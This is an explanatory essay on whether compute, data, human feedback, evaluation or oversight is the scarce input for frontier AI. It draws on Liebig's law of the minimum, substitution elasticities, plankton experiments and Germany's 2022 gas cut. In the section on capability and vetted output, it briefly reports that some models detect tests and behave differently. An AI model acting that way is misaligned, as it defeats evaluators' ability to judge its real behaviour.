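# The law of the minimum and frontier AI: is evaluation or oversight the scarce input?

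## What does the law of the minimum say, and what are the inputs to frontier AI?

The law of the minimum is a rule from agricultural chemistry. Under the rule, the nutrient in shortest supply relative to a crop's need limits the harvest, and adding more of any other nutrient does not increase it. Ecologists later applied the rule to plankton and bacteria, and economists use a similar rule in models of production.

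Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, also needs several things at once: chips, text to learn from, human ratings, tests, and people to oversee the work. A company with money to spend, or a government that wants to speed up or slow down development, would like to know which of these is in short supply.

### Sprengel, Liebig and the barrel

The rule is usually named after the German chemist Justus von Liebig (1803–1873), but his countryman Carl Sprengel (1787–1859) stated it first. Sprengel had trained under a leading advocate of the humus theory, which held that plants live on extracts of decayed organic matter and make whatever else they need, such as potassium, by an internal vital force. In 1826 Sprengel published analyses showing that those extracts contained nitrates, sulphates, chlorides and phosphates, and he concluded that these salts were the real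 plant food.

Two years later he tried to explain why salt worked as a fertiliser on some fields and did nothing on others. He reasoned that the fields where it did nothing either had enough salt already or lacked something else. If a plant needs 12 substances, he wrote, "it will not grow if any one of these is missing", and it will grow poorly if there is too little of any one of them. *On the Origin of the Theory of Mineral Nutrition of Plants* (Van der Ploeg, Böhm and Kirkham, 1999) identifies this passage as his first formulation of the law.

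Liebig's 1840 book on agricultural chemistry did not specifically discuss the law. He set it out in three parts in 1855, but van der Ploeg and colleagues judge that he did not formulate it clearly until 1862. Sprengel complained that Liebig had used his work without proper credit, and Liebig ignored him. The law became known by Liebig's name because he was already a celebrity and his book came out when people on both sides of the Atlantic were worried about worn-out soils and famine. In 1955 the association of German agricultural research stations avoided taking sides by creating a Sprengel-Liebig Medal.

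The usual picture of the law is a wooden barrel whose staves, the upright boards, differ in length. The barrel can hold water only up to the top of the shortest stave. Lengthening any other stave does not raise the water level, and lengthening the shortest raises it only as far as the next shortest. The height of a stave represents the supply of a nutrient relative to the plant's need for it, not the number of kilograms supplied.

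### The formula and a worked example

Let Y be output, x1, x2 and so on the supplies of the inputs, and a1, a2 and so on the amount of each input that one unit of output requires. Then:

Y = min(x1/a1, x2/a2, ...)

Each fraction is the output that one input could support if nothing else ran short. Actual output equals the smallest fraction. Economists call this expression Leontief's production function. *Inhibition of bacterial growth by antibiotics* (2025), which presents a mathematical model of cell metabolism, takes its version of the law from that function.

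*Integrating the production functions of Liebig, Michaelis–Menten, Mitscherlich and Liebscher* (Nijland, Schouls and Goudriaan, 2008) models a crop in which each gram of dry plant matter contains 0.02 grams of nitrogen and 0.002 grams of phosphorus. The climate limits growth to about 20 grams per square metre per day, however well the farmer feeds the crop. Suppose a field supplies 0.5 grams of nitrogen and 0.015 grams of phosphorus per square metre per day. The growth figures below are in grams per square metre per day.

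| Case | Nitrogen could support | Phosphorus could support | Climate ceiling | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25 | 7.5 | 20 | 7.5 |
| Farmer doubles the nitrogen | 50 | 7.5 | 20 | 7.5 |
| Farmer quadruples the phosphorus instead | 25 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Doubling the nitrogen wastes money because phosphorus is the limiting input, meaning the one whose increase would raise output while the others stay fixed. Quadrupling the phosphorus raises growth by a factor of only about 2.7, because the climate becomes the limit at 20 grams. Beyond that point, adding more of either fertiliser has no effect, so the last third of the phosphorus is wasted.

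Dividing the supply of each input by the need for it matters as much as finding the minimum. A field with 0.1 grams of nitrogen and 0.03 grams of phosphorus has less phosphorus by weight, but nitrogen limits growth because there is enough of it for only 5 grams of growth, while there is enough phosphorus for 15. *Law of the Minimum Paradoxes* (Gorban, Pokidysheva and colleagues, 2009) makes the general point that two factors can't be compared until they are on a common scale. For crops, chemists can do this by measuring how much of each nutrient a gram of the plant contains. The conversion is much harder for AI, because a chip, a page of text and an hour of an expert's time have no common unit, and nobody has a settled figure for how much of each a given improvement requires.

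An online calculator from a Stanford course omits this step. It applies the law to AI computing capacity by taking the smallest of four annual growth rates: 45% for chip production, 35% for networking, 28% for memory bandwidth and 15% for energy, which makes energy the bottleneck. But the slowest-growing input need not be the scarce one. If data centres began with twice the power their chips needed, it would take about three years at those rates for power to become a limit. The calculator's makers call it a toy for teaching, not a forecasting model.

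### The three conditions on its use

The formula is only safe to use in a steady state, with everything else equal, and with the interaction between the factors under control.

In a steady state, the supplies of the inputs and the process that uses them do not change over the period in question. Under Liebig's formula, a plot of growth against nitrogen rises in a straight line and then goes flat at a sharp corner. Nijland and colleagues point out that the corner stays sharp only while the rates of supply and production are constant. In a real field, nutrients may limit the crop on a clear day and light may limit it on a cloudy one. Over a whole season, the corner blurs into a curve, and no single input limits the harvest. Organisms also adapt. Gorban and colleagues prove that if an organism obeys the law in a fixed environment, adaptation tends to even out the pressure from the different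 factors until none stands out.

"Everything else equal", or ceteris paribus, means that only one input changes at a time, which biologists can arrange in a laboratory. For the experiments in *Evolutionary implications of Liebig's law of the minimum*, researchers grew the bacterium *E. coli* for 24 hours in twelve mixtures, combining four levels of nitrogen with three of magnesium. At a fixed level of magnesium, nitrogen was limiting where adding more of it increased the population, and magnesium was limiting where adding nitrogen made no difference. If the researchers had only raised both together, they could not have told which one was limiting.

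Controlled interaction means that the supply of one input does not alter how much of another is available or necessary. Gorban and colleagues list exceptions, including a marine case in which a shortage of zinc leaves an organism unable to take up carbon. In AI, every extra chip needs extra electricity, an interaction that the Stanford calculator's makers include among their simplifications. Inputs can also partly replace one another or limit growth jointly, and in those cases the barrel analogy fails altogether.

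The evidence for the law of the minimum is mixed even in biology. *The Return of von Liebig's "Law of the Minimum"* (Paris, 1992) compared statistical models on experiments with maize given nitrogen and phosphorus and cotton given nitrogen and irrigation water, and found that the law fitted best. *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum* (Tang and Riley, 2021) tested it against two smoother models. All three fitted the algae data about equally well, but the law fitted poorly for pot-grown wetland plants, which seemed short of nitrogen and phosphorus at the same time. Tang and Riley call the law a "crude approximation" of the underlying chemistry. If the law can fail for plants in pots, a claim that a single input limits an entire industry needs its own evidence.

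### The inputs to a frontier model

Developers build a frontier model in stages, and the candidate inputs enter at different points.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The main inputs are data and compute. Data is the material a model learns from, such as text, code, images and, increasingly, records of someone carrying out a task step by step. Some sceptics of rapid automation think these records will be the hardest data to get. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses their objection that AI would need millions of such records for every job. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models. Pretraining and every later stage use a great deal of it, so a shortage can affect almost any stage.

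Post-training comes next, and turns a predictor of text into a model that follows instructions and carries out tasks. Human feedback enters at this stage, as people rate the model's answers, correct them, or write expert problems for it to practise on. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The balance between the stages has shifted. *Long form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* credits the jump from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-4 largely to more data and compute in pretraining, and the later step to o1 to post-training. In February 2026 Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts. According to heise online's news account of the review, *AI Safety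 Report 2026*, improvements in capability now come increasingly from post-training. Such a shift changes how much of each input a unit of progress requires, so an old diagnosis of the limiting input can go out of date even if no supply has changed.

Before a model is released, somebody has to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Evaluation capacity is the tests, graders, computing power and specialists available for that job. It overlaps with human feedback, since the same expert might write both training problems and test questions, but evaluation uses this work to measure the model rather than to change it. Much of the testing happens between the end of training and release, though developers also test during training to decide whether to continue a run.

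Oversight bandwidth is the amount of AI work that people, with tools they have reason to trust, can check and correct in a given time. Oversight covers the work a model produces, such as the code it writes, the experiments it runs and the actions it takes on a company's computers, whereas evaluation covers the model itself. Oversight matters to customers after release, and also earlier, wherever AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) help build the next model. An engineer can read only a limited amount of code in a day, however fast the agents write it.

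These five inputs leave out algorithms and research labour, which both matter. Algorithms are the methods by which developers turn data and compute into a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them with compute and data as things governments might hope to control. They fit the barrel awkwardly because a better algorithm reduces the chips or text needed for each unit of output, rather than adding to the supply. In the formula, it lowers an a and leaves the x unchanged. Research labour is the work of the people who invent the algorithms and design the experiments. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) observe that computing resources have doubled roughly every two years, while patents and publications have taken ten years to double. They argue that AI researchers are also a crucial input, and that their contribution can help explain the difference.

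### Capability and vetted output

So far "output" has meant either capability (what models can do) or vetted output (models, or pieces of AI work, that somebody has checked to a stated standard). People who disagree about the bottleneck in AI are sometimes just talking about different outputs.

Suppose a company has enough compute, data and feedback to train ten model versions a year, and 2,000 hours of specialist time to check them. If a full check takes 500 hours, it can vet four of the ten. If it doubles its compute, and has the data and feedback to match, it produces twenty versions but still vets four. If it doubles the specialist hours instead, it still produces ten but vets eight. Compute may well be the limiting input for what the company can build, while evaluation is the limiting input for what it can vouch for. With ten versions and more than 5,000 specialist hours, the same input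 would limit both, because the specialists could check every version the company produced.

The 500 hours can also vary. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the review by Bengio and colleagues, reports that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A tester who suspects this has to do more work to reach the same confidence. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the review's description of an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark scores alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. A high score is therefore evidence of capability, but it is far from enough to vet a model.

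The two outputs are not entirely separate. Reinforcement learning needs a grader that can recognise a better answer, and without one, training has nothing to reinforce. A shortage of good graders can therefore limit capability as well as the checking of it.

AI also differs from a field of maize in that a company that lacks evaluators can still release its model, whereas a plant that lacks phosphorus cannot grow. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the review, describes why companies are tempted to do so, which is that developers must trade speed to market against the thoroughness of their safety tests. Vetted output requires checking by definition, but checking limits what reaches the public only where the company or its customers insist on it or the law requires it.

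## How could anyone tell which input is limiting?

In the barrel, no amount of one input can make up for a lack of another, but in most production one input can partly replace another. A farmer short of labourers can buy a bigger tractor, and a company short of testers can automate some of its tests. How far an input limits output therefore depends on how easily others can replace it, and economists have a formula that covers every case from no substitution to perfect substitution.

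### The law as one end of a scale

Let K and L be the supplies of two inputs, each counted relative to the need for it. The constant-elasticity production function is:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of K, and r sets how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r). If K becomes 1% more expensive relative to L, a producer minimizing its costs cuts its ratio of K to L by about s percent, or half a percent when s is 0.5. If s is zero, the producer keeps the same proportions whatever the prices.

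As s approaches zero, the formula becomes Y = min(K, L), the law of the minimum. At s = 1, it becomes K^a × L^(1−a), the Cobb-Douglas function. When s is very large, the inputs are almost interchangeable.

Suppose that a is 0.5 and the producer has one unit of K and ten of L.

| Elasticity s | Output with K = 1, L = 10 | Output if K doubles | Output if L doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
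| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 7.5 |

At s = 0, nine of the ten units of L are useless. At s = 0.5, r is −1, so output is 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. Adding L shrinks only the second fraction in the brackets, so output can never pass 1/0.5 = 2.

Every elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling of this kind, but its height depends heavily on the elasticity. With the same weights and one unit of K, the ceiling is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9. There is no ceiling at 1 or above. An input can eventually stop progress only if the elasticity is below 1, and it can do so soon only if the elasticity is well below 1. This is why the disputed estimates of the elasticity for AI research matter so much.

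The scarcest input is the most useful one to expand only when substitution is hard. In the bottom row of the table, where s = 2, the producer gains far more by doubling L, even though K is ten times scarcer.

### What one more unit is worth

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the others held fixed. For a small addition of K, the formula gives a marginal product of a(Y/K)^(1/s). At s = 0.5, this is 1.65 for K and 0.017 for L, a hundredfold difference. At s = 2, it is 1.04 for K and 0.33 for L. A unit of K still adds more output than a unit of L, but doubling L adds ten units while doubling K adds only one, which explains the bottom row.

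The shadow price of an input is the most a producer would pay for one more unit of it. If each unit of output sells for $1,000 and s is 0.5, the shadow price is about $1,650 for K and $17 for L. If K sells for $500, the producer should keep buying it until another unit is worth only $500, which in this example happens at ten units of K, the same as its amount of L. At that point K no longer limits output more than L does. So an input stays limiting, in any sense that matters to the producer, only while something prevents the producer from buying enough of it. We can detect this when the input's shadow price stays well above its market price.

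Researchers can't measure an input's shadow price directly, but they can look for evidence of which input is limiting. They can add one input while holding the rest fixed, compare how much producers will pay for more of each, see which inputs sit idle while others are in short supply, or observe what slows when the supply of one is cut.

### Adding one input at a time

The direct test is to add more of one input, hold the others fixed, and measure the change in output. Crop scientists have long run such trials. In one case that Arthur Wallace cited for his rival "law of the maximum", soybeans short only of phosphorus reached 83% of full growth, and soybeans short only of nitrogen reached 71%. Under the law of the minimum, soybeans short of both should also have reached 71%, because nitrogen was the more limiting nutrient. They reached 57%, close to the 59% that comes from multiplying the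 two fractions, so relieving either shortage would have increased growth.

In 1909 the German agronomist Eilhard Mitscherlich proposed a different curve from Liebig's for how yield responds to a nutrient. In his law of diminishing returns, each extra dose closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the maximum yield. If the maximum is 20 grams and the first dose closes half the gap, yield goes from 0 to 10 grams, then to 15, then to 17.5. The curve has no corner where the nutrient stops being limiting, so a farmer can ask only how much another dose would add. Nijland and colleagues derive both curves as special cases of one model, so the two are not outright rivals.

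Statistical comparisons have disagreed. In 1989, O'Neill and colleagues analysed eleven sets of growth data and preferred an additive model to the law of the minimum. Paris's 1992 comparison on maize and cotton favoured the law. A year later, Sinclair and Park published a critique titled *Inadequacy of the Liebig limiting-factor paradigm for explaining varying crop yields*.

The largest body of evidence now comes from the sea. *Global analysis of ocean phytoplankton nutrient limitation reveals high prevalence of co-limitation* (Browning and Moore, 2023) compiles 159 assessments of what limits phytoplankton, the drifting microscopic algae at the base of the marine food web. In a typical experiment, researchers divide seawater among bottles, then add nitrogen to some, iron to others, both to a third group and nothing to the controls. After a set period, 48 hours in one example, they measure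 chlorophyll to estimate the quantity of algae. If the bottles given only iron contain more chlorophyll than the controls, iron was limiting.

The method makes two assumptions that are hard to check. The first is that researchers add only the nutrients they intend to, which is difficult with elements such as zinc that easily contaminate samples. The second is that losses to grazing animals, viruses and natural death differ between bottles by no more than the effect of the nutrient. Browning and Moore required at least three bottles per treatment, except for a few trials in which ships had spread iron over kilometres of open sea.

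Nitrogen was the primary limiting nutrient in 39% of the experiments and iron in 32%. Another 9% showed co-limitation by nitrogen and iron, where two or more inputs limit output at the same time and the algae needed both together. Browning and Moore distinguish this from serial limitation, where one nutrient raises growth and a second raises it further once the first has been supplied. They found co-limitation or serial limitation in 43% of experiments. That may be an underestimate because many experiments didn't test for either, and most of those in the Southern Ocean added only iron.

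Growth also rose with the number of nutrients added. The average net growth rate was 0.03 per day with none, 0.20 with one, 0.42 with two and 0.73 with three. Over two days, chlorophyll increases about 1.5 times at a rate of 0.20 and more than four times at 0.73. The number of nutrients accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in growth rates. Some of the trend arises because researchers working in warm water tended to add more nutrients, but it remains after correcting for temperature.

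Serial limitation is what the law's barrel implies, since lengthening the shortest stave makes the next-shortest one the limit. Even strict co-limitation fits a barrel whose two shortest staves are the same length. Gorban and colleagues make a similar point, and separate this case from others that do break the law. For instance, zinc and cobalt can do the same job inside some marine organisms, so more of either can help.

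When two inputs are equally scarce, testing them one at a time can hide the limit. If nitrogen and iron limit growth equally, adding either one alone produces no response, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination avoids this mistake, but the number of combinations doubles with each new input. Two nutrients need four kinds of bottle, and the five main inputs to frontier AI would need 32 versions of the same company. Nobody can run such a trial on an industry, though a developer can run one on small models.

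In the ocean, the limiting nutrient can often be predicted without an experiment. Browning and Moore divided the concentration of each nutrient by the amount that phytoplankton need on average, and predicted that the nutrient with the lowest ratio would be limiting. Experiments confirmed 73.6% of these predictions and flatly contradicted only one. In most of the remaining cases, the predicted nutrient was co-limiting with another. But the method depends on knowing the proportions in which phytoplankton use nutrients, such as about 16 atoms of nitrogen for each atom of phosphorus, and AI has no equivalent proportions for its inputs.

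Even with good recipes, the limiting input may differ between members of a mixed population. *Community Interaction Co-limitation* notes that marine microbes' needs for trace metals can vary more than a hundredfold, both between groups and with growing conditions. The same water may leave one species short of iron and another short of nitrogen, so the community responds to both. An industry made up of a few large companies and many small ones could easily behave the same way.

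### What producers will pay

Prices are far easier to collect than experimental results. The LessWrong essay *constraints and slackness as a worldview generator* proposes using them, along with the technology people choose, to judge which input is scarce. Where capital is scarce, returns on investment should be high, and people should be doing jobs by hand that machines could do. Where capital is plentiful, returns should be low and machines should be doing those jobs. The choice of technology is useful evidence because a producer who goes to great trouble to save an input presumably finds it hard to get.

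A high price doesn't by itself show that an input is limiting, since some things are expensive to make. A company that can buy as much as it likes of everything will keep buying until the last dollar it spends on each input brings the same return. At that point no input is limiting, even if one costs $30,000 a unit and another $30. But if a supplier rations its customers instead of charging more, another unit would be worth more to them than the list price. Some inputs, such as a manager's attention, have no market price, and a salary is at best a rough guide to what that attention is worth.

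A better sign is an input's share of total spending, and how that share changes. When the elasticity is below 1, an input's share grows as it becomes scarcer, because its price rises faster than its quantity falls. In the example with one unit of K and ten of L, if the producer pays each input its marginal product, K's share of revenue is 91% at s = 0.5 and only 24% at s = 2. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023), a study of Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022, uses this relationship in a rule of thumb. The loss to the economy is roughly the percentage cut in the input multiplied by the average of its spending share before and after. In one calculation, gas imports fall by 30% and their share of national spending quadruples from 1.2% to 4.8%, which gives a loss of about 1%. The rule's weakness is that the forecaster has to guess the later share, which largely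 determines the estimated loss.

Development economists have experience in looking for a binding constraint, their term for whatever most holds back a country's growth. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) arranged the search as a decision tree and discussed the evidence needed to move from one branch to the next. Development banks took up the method, but Valerie Mercer-Blackman complained on the Asian Development Bank's blog that it seldom produced priorities, because in practice "almost every issue can be shown" to be a major constraint in some context, whether poor roads, missing skills or expensive credit.

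Her complaint is what we would expect from the production function. At any elasticity above zero, every input has a positive marginal product, so the answer to whether more of it would help is always yes. The useful question is how much more output a dollar would produce if spent on this input rather than the next best one.

### What stands idle

Under the pure law of the minimum, the limiting input is easy to identify because every other input is partly idle. Factory managers reason this way when they look for the machine with the longest queue in front of it. The test is less reliable in practice, because a sensible owner keeps some inputs idle on purpose.

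A workshop might pay an inspector $100 an hour and rent machines at $2 an hour each. Ten machines make enough parts, on average, to keep the inspector busy, but they make them at an uneven rate, so the inspector spends a third of the time waiting. With twenty machines, the inspector always has something to inspect, and about half of the machines are idle at any moment because the inspector has not checked their last batch. The extra ten machines cost $20 an hour and save about $33 worth of the inspector's time, so the owner is right to rent them.

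The idle machines in the workshop show that another machine would add almost nothing to output. Another inspector would raise output, but the extra parts may not be worth the $100 an hour that the inspector would cost. For the person paying, inspectors are in short supply only if the extra parts are worth more than that, which the idle machines don't show. Similarly, an AI agent that waits overnight for someone to approve its work may not mean that reviewers are in short supply, if the delay does almost no harm.

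An idle input is better evidence of a shortage elsewhere when it is expensive. Companies rarely plan to leave a billion dollars' worth of equipment in a warehouse, so if it is there, something else has probably run short. Even then, the cause may be a late delivery or bad planning rather than a lasting shortage. Some expensive equipment is also idle by design, such as a combine harvester, which a farmer needs for only a few weeks a year.

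### When a supply is cut

Wars, disasters and embargoes can take an input away from a whole economy, which researchers can't do. Before the invasion of Ukraine, Germany bought about 55% of its gas from Russia. In March 2022 the head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germans knowingly wanted to destroy their entire economy by giving up Russian gas. Earlier that month, a group of economists including Moll and Schularick had predicted that a complete stop would reduce output by 1% to 3% in the first year.

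Much of the disagreement was about the elasticity. Moll and colleagues illustrate it with the constant-elasticity function, taking gas to be 1% of the economy's inputs by value. If the elasticity is exactly zero, a 20% cut in gas lowers output by 20%, because a fifth of the country's workers and machines become useless. If it is 0.05, output falls by 2.7%. If it is 1, output falls by 0.2%. Even a little substitution prevents most of the loss because gas is such a small share of inputs. If gas were 2% of inputs, the loss at 0.05 would be 4.5%.

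That protection runs out as the cut gets deeper, so an input that is replaceable at the margin can still become a hard limit. In the same function, with the elasticity still at 0.05 and the share at 1%, a 50% cut causes a loss of about 36%.

Russia reduced gas deliveries from June 2022 and shut the main pipeline at the end of August. German gas consumption fell by about 20%, and by 26% in industry. Output in gas-intensive sectors such as chemicals and glass dropped by as much as 20%, but industrial production as a whole declined only slightly. The economy shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Studies financed by trade unions and business associations had forecast losses of 6% to 12%.

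BASF's chief may still have been right about his own plants. Moll and colleagues argue that industrialists see a world of fixed proportions because single production processes do use inputs in fixed proportions. An economy has more options, because a manufacturer can import a gas-intensive chemical such as ammonia instead of making it, and customers can switch to goods that need less gas. The economist Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that firms that cannot substitute at all can add up to an economy with an elasticity of 1. Substitution also gets easier with time. Nobody can convert a glass furnace from gas to fuel oil overnight, but a German firm did it over some months.

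The Japanese earthquake of March 2011 shows the other extreme. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2019) studied American affiliates of Japanese companies that depended on parts from Japan. The affiliates' output fell immediately, by about as much as their imports, which implies an elasticity close to zero. These individual firms had only weeks or months to find other suppliers, whereas the German figures cover a whole economy over more than half a year. An estimate of how far an input limits AI should therefore state whether it refers to one company or to the industry, and over what period.

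Supply cuts are imperfect tests of which input is limiting. Germany replaced much of the Russian gas with imports from elsewhere, so it never had to manage without 55% of its supply. No one can observe how the economy would have done if the gas had kept flowing. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, added that predictions of this kind assume that governments leave price signals and incentives in place, and that there are many examples of bad policy. The result also depends on which output is measured. GDP barely fell, but German real wages fell more in 2022 than in any other year since records began in 1950.

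Evidence from cuts also has a flaw that better data would not fix. A cut shows what happens with less of an input, but people who ask about a limiting input usually want to know what would happen with more. If a power company disconnects a factory, production stops, but doubling the factory's electricity might not raise production at all. When a barrel's two shortest staves are equally short, shortening either one lowers the water level, but lengthening only one does not raise it. An embargo can therefore prove that an input is necessary without showing whether it is limiting.

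### Why adaptation hides the limit

The proof that adaptation evens out the factors makes equal staves the expected result rather than a rare coincidence. Gorban and colleagues compare adaptation to a cooper who repairs the barrel and always starts with the shortest stave, because work on any other would be wasted.

Say the staves are 1, 4 and 8 units high, and the cooper has enough wood to add five units in total. The first three units raise the shortest stave to 4, level with the second. The cooper then has to raise both together, so the last two units add one to each, leaving the staves at 5, 5 and 8. The barrel now holds five times as much water as before, and it no longer has a single shortest stave. With eleven units of wood, all three staves would have reached 8.

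Before the cooper repaired the barrel, an experimenter could have found the limiting stave by lengthening the staves one at a time. After the repair, lengthening any single stave makes no difference. The barrel followed the law of the minimum throughout, which is why the cooper had reason to make the repair that removed the evidence. Gorban and colleagues call this the law of the minimum paradox.

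The ecologists Bloom, Chapin and Mooney had used economics to reach a similar result in 1985. They argued that a plant should divide its effort so that an extra unit of effort on any resource would yield the same growth, which leaves the plant equally limited by all of them. A company does the same with money when it buys inputs until the last dollar spent on each brings the same return.

*Prochlorococcus*, a very common marine bacterium, carries many genes for coping with phosphorus shortage in the warmer parts of the North Atlantic. Yet in the experiments that Browning and Moore compiled, nitrogen was the primary limiting nutrient in those waters, and phosphorus was not the primary limiting nutrient anywhere. They suggest that the adaptations may keep phosphorus from becoming the main limit, for example by letting cells take it from dissolved organic matter. So signs of a shortage may mean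 that an organism has adapted to it. In a company, loud complaints about a shortage may likewise come from people who are already working around it.

Gorban and colleagues' evidence from human physiology is less direct. They studied people who had moved to the Russian Far North, and measured the activity of six enzymes in their white blood cells after six months. Among 54 people who had fallen ill during the first weeks, the enzymes tended to rise and fall together. The strong correlations added up to 5.81, against 1.36 among 98 people who had stayed healthy. They argue that in a poorly adapted group one uncompensated stress makes many traits vary together, while in a well-adapted group no single factor dominates. The results fit the theory, but correlations between enzymes don't directly measure what limits anyone. The "adaptation energy" that plays the part of the cooper's wood in their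 model is also a theoretical quantity that nobody has measured.

The theorem also assumes that the system directs its resources where they help most, and that the factors combine as the law of the minimum describes. Where harmful factors amplify each other, Gorban and colleagues find that adaptation has the opposite effect, because the best response is to neutralise some factors completely and leave others alone, so fewer of them matter afterwards.

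The paradox does suggest looking for a single limiting input soon after a sudden change in supplies or methods. *Dynamic and Thermodynamic Models of Adaptation* (2021), a review of this line of work, notes that when adaptation is lost, the factors become unequal again and a single limiting factor reappears. The same should happen in an industry after such a change, until its managers have had time to move money around.

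How long that takes depends on how much wood it takes to lengthen each stave. Suppose that in the same barrel, lengthening the shortest stave by one unit takes ten units of wood. If the cooper uses all five units available, the stave goes from 1 to 1.5 and is still easily the shortest. In an industry with a lot of money to spend, the inputs most likely to stay limiting are the ones that spending increases slowly.

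## Is compute the limiting input?

Of the five inputs, compute has the best-documented shortage. Its price is rising, and at least one leading developer limits customers' usage at busy times. But most of this evidence concerns serving customers. A chip shortage may also slow the research behind better models, depending on how far skilled researchers can make up for running fewer experiments. The first attempt to measure this produced two opposite results.

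### Spending, prices and rationing

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a prospectus in October 2026 ahead of selling shares to the public. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that compute was the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter against revenue of $11.6 billion. Compute cost close to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. It cost $433 million in all of 2023.

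Anthropic has also committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Two items that Forlini describes separately, $120.5 billion of deals with SpaceX and $125.2 billion of data-centre leases, would account for most of the difference. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026.

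Rising prices and rationing are better signs of a shortage than high spending. Analysts measure other AI chips against Nvidia's H100. On a one-year contract, its rental price fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of chip time rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, even though the world's stock of AI compute had tripled the year before.

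Anthropic agreed that spring to pay up to $15 billion a year for one of SpaceX's data centres and part of another, more than twice what it had spent on all its compute in 2025. It also cut customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to use its models at other times. A company that turns away paying work for lack of chips would presumably pay more than the going rate for extra ones, which means that its shadow price for chips is above the market price. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the whole industry in April, predicting that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion during the year and still fall short of demand.

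### Is demand outgrowing supply?

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often a little shorter than a word. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens Nvidia's newest chips, about 40% of all AI computing power, could produce if they all ran a large open model called Kimi K2.6. The estimate is about 20 billion output tokens per second for short requests, but only 500 million for the very long requests typical of AI coding agents. Demand for output tokens is much harder to estimate and could be anywhere from 200 million to 4 billion per second. It appears to be growing about tenfold a year, while supply grows 3.4-fold.

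Those growth rates make a shortage likely eventually, but its date depends on the starting levels, as it did for the power supply in the Stanford calculator. Under the high estimate of demand, supply is at most five times demand (20 billion tokens against 4 billion), and at these rates that surplus would last about a year and a half. For the longest requests, the high estimate of demand is already eight times the supply.

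The estimate is uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind today's tokens are, and a brief summary in a search result takes far less compute to produce than the same number of tokens from a frontier model. Supply may also be growing faster than it was. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that capacity for agents' work had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for raw computing power. If supply grew 4.6 times a year, the fivefold surplus would last about two years.

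The gap between those two numbers arises because "compute" is itself a bundle of inputs. A chip has to do arithmetic and also fetch data from memory, and Epoch AI's model assumes that the slower of the two sets the total time. This is the law of the minimum inside a machine. For one rack of 72 chips answering short requests, the model gives these times, before any allowance for real-world inefficiency:

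| Customers served at once | Time for arithmetic | Time for moving data | Limiting input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.6 seconds | 1.1 seconds | Memory bandwidth |
| 870 | 1.3 seconds | 1.3 seconds | Both |
| 1,500 | 2.3 seconds | 1.6 seconds | Arithmetic |

Engineers adapt much as Gorban's cooper does. They can have the chips start the arithmetic for the next batch of requests while data for the current one is still loading, so less computing and data-transfer capacity goes unused.

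### A minority of the world's chips

The shortage looks different for a single rich company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The last column below compares each estimate with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then operating worldwide.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total |
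|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together they had about 38%. The world total assumes that chips start operating three months after they are sold. If the delay is six months, only about 12 million chips were running and their share was closer to half, although a longer delay would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta. The remaining chips were used to select advertisements and social media posts, run smaller companies' models, generate images, and do scientific work.

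At the end of 2025, a leading developer could still get more compute by outbidding another buyer, but the industry as a whole cannot. Similarly, one German manufacturer could import ammonia more easily than the world could have replaced its gas. If compute still limits a leading developer, something must be stopping it from buying more.

Money doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, and its suppliers have borrowed easily on the strength of its promises to pay. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom, which profits from the chips involved, guarantees most of the loans for the chips, but investors lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5% interest.

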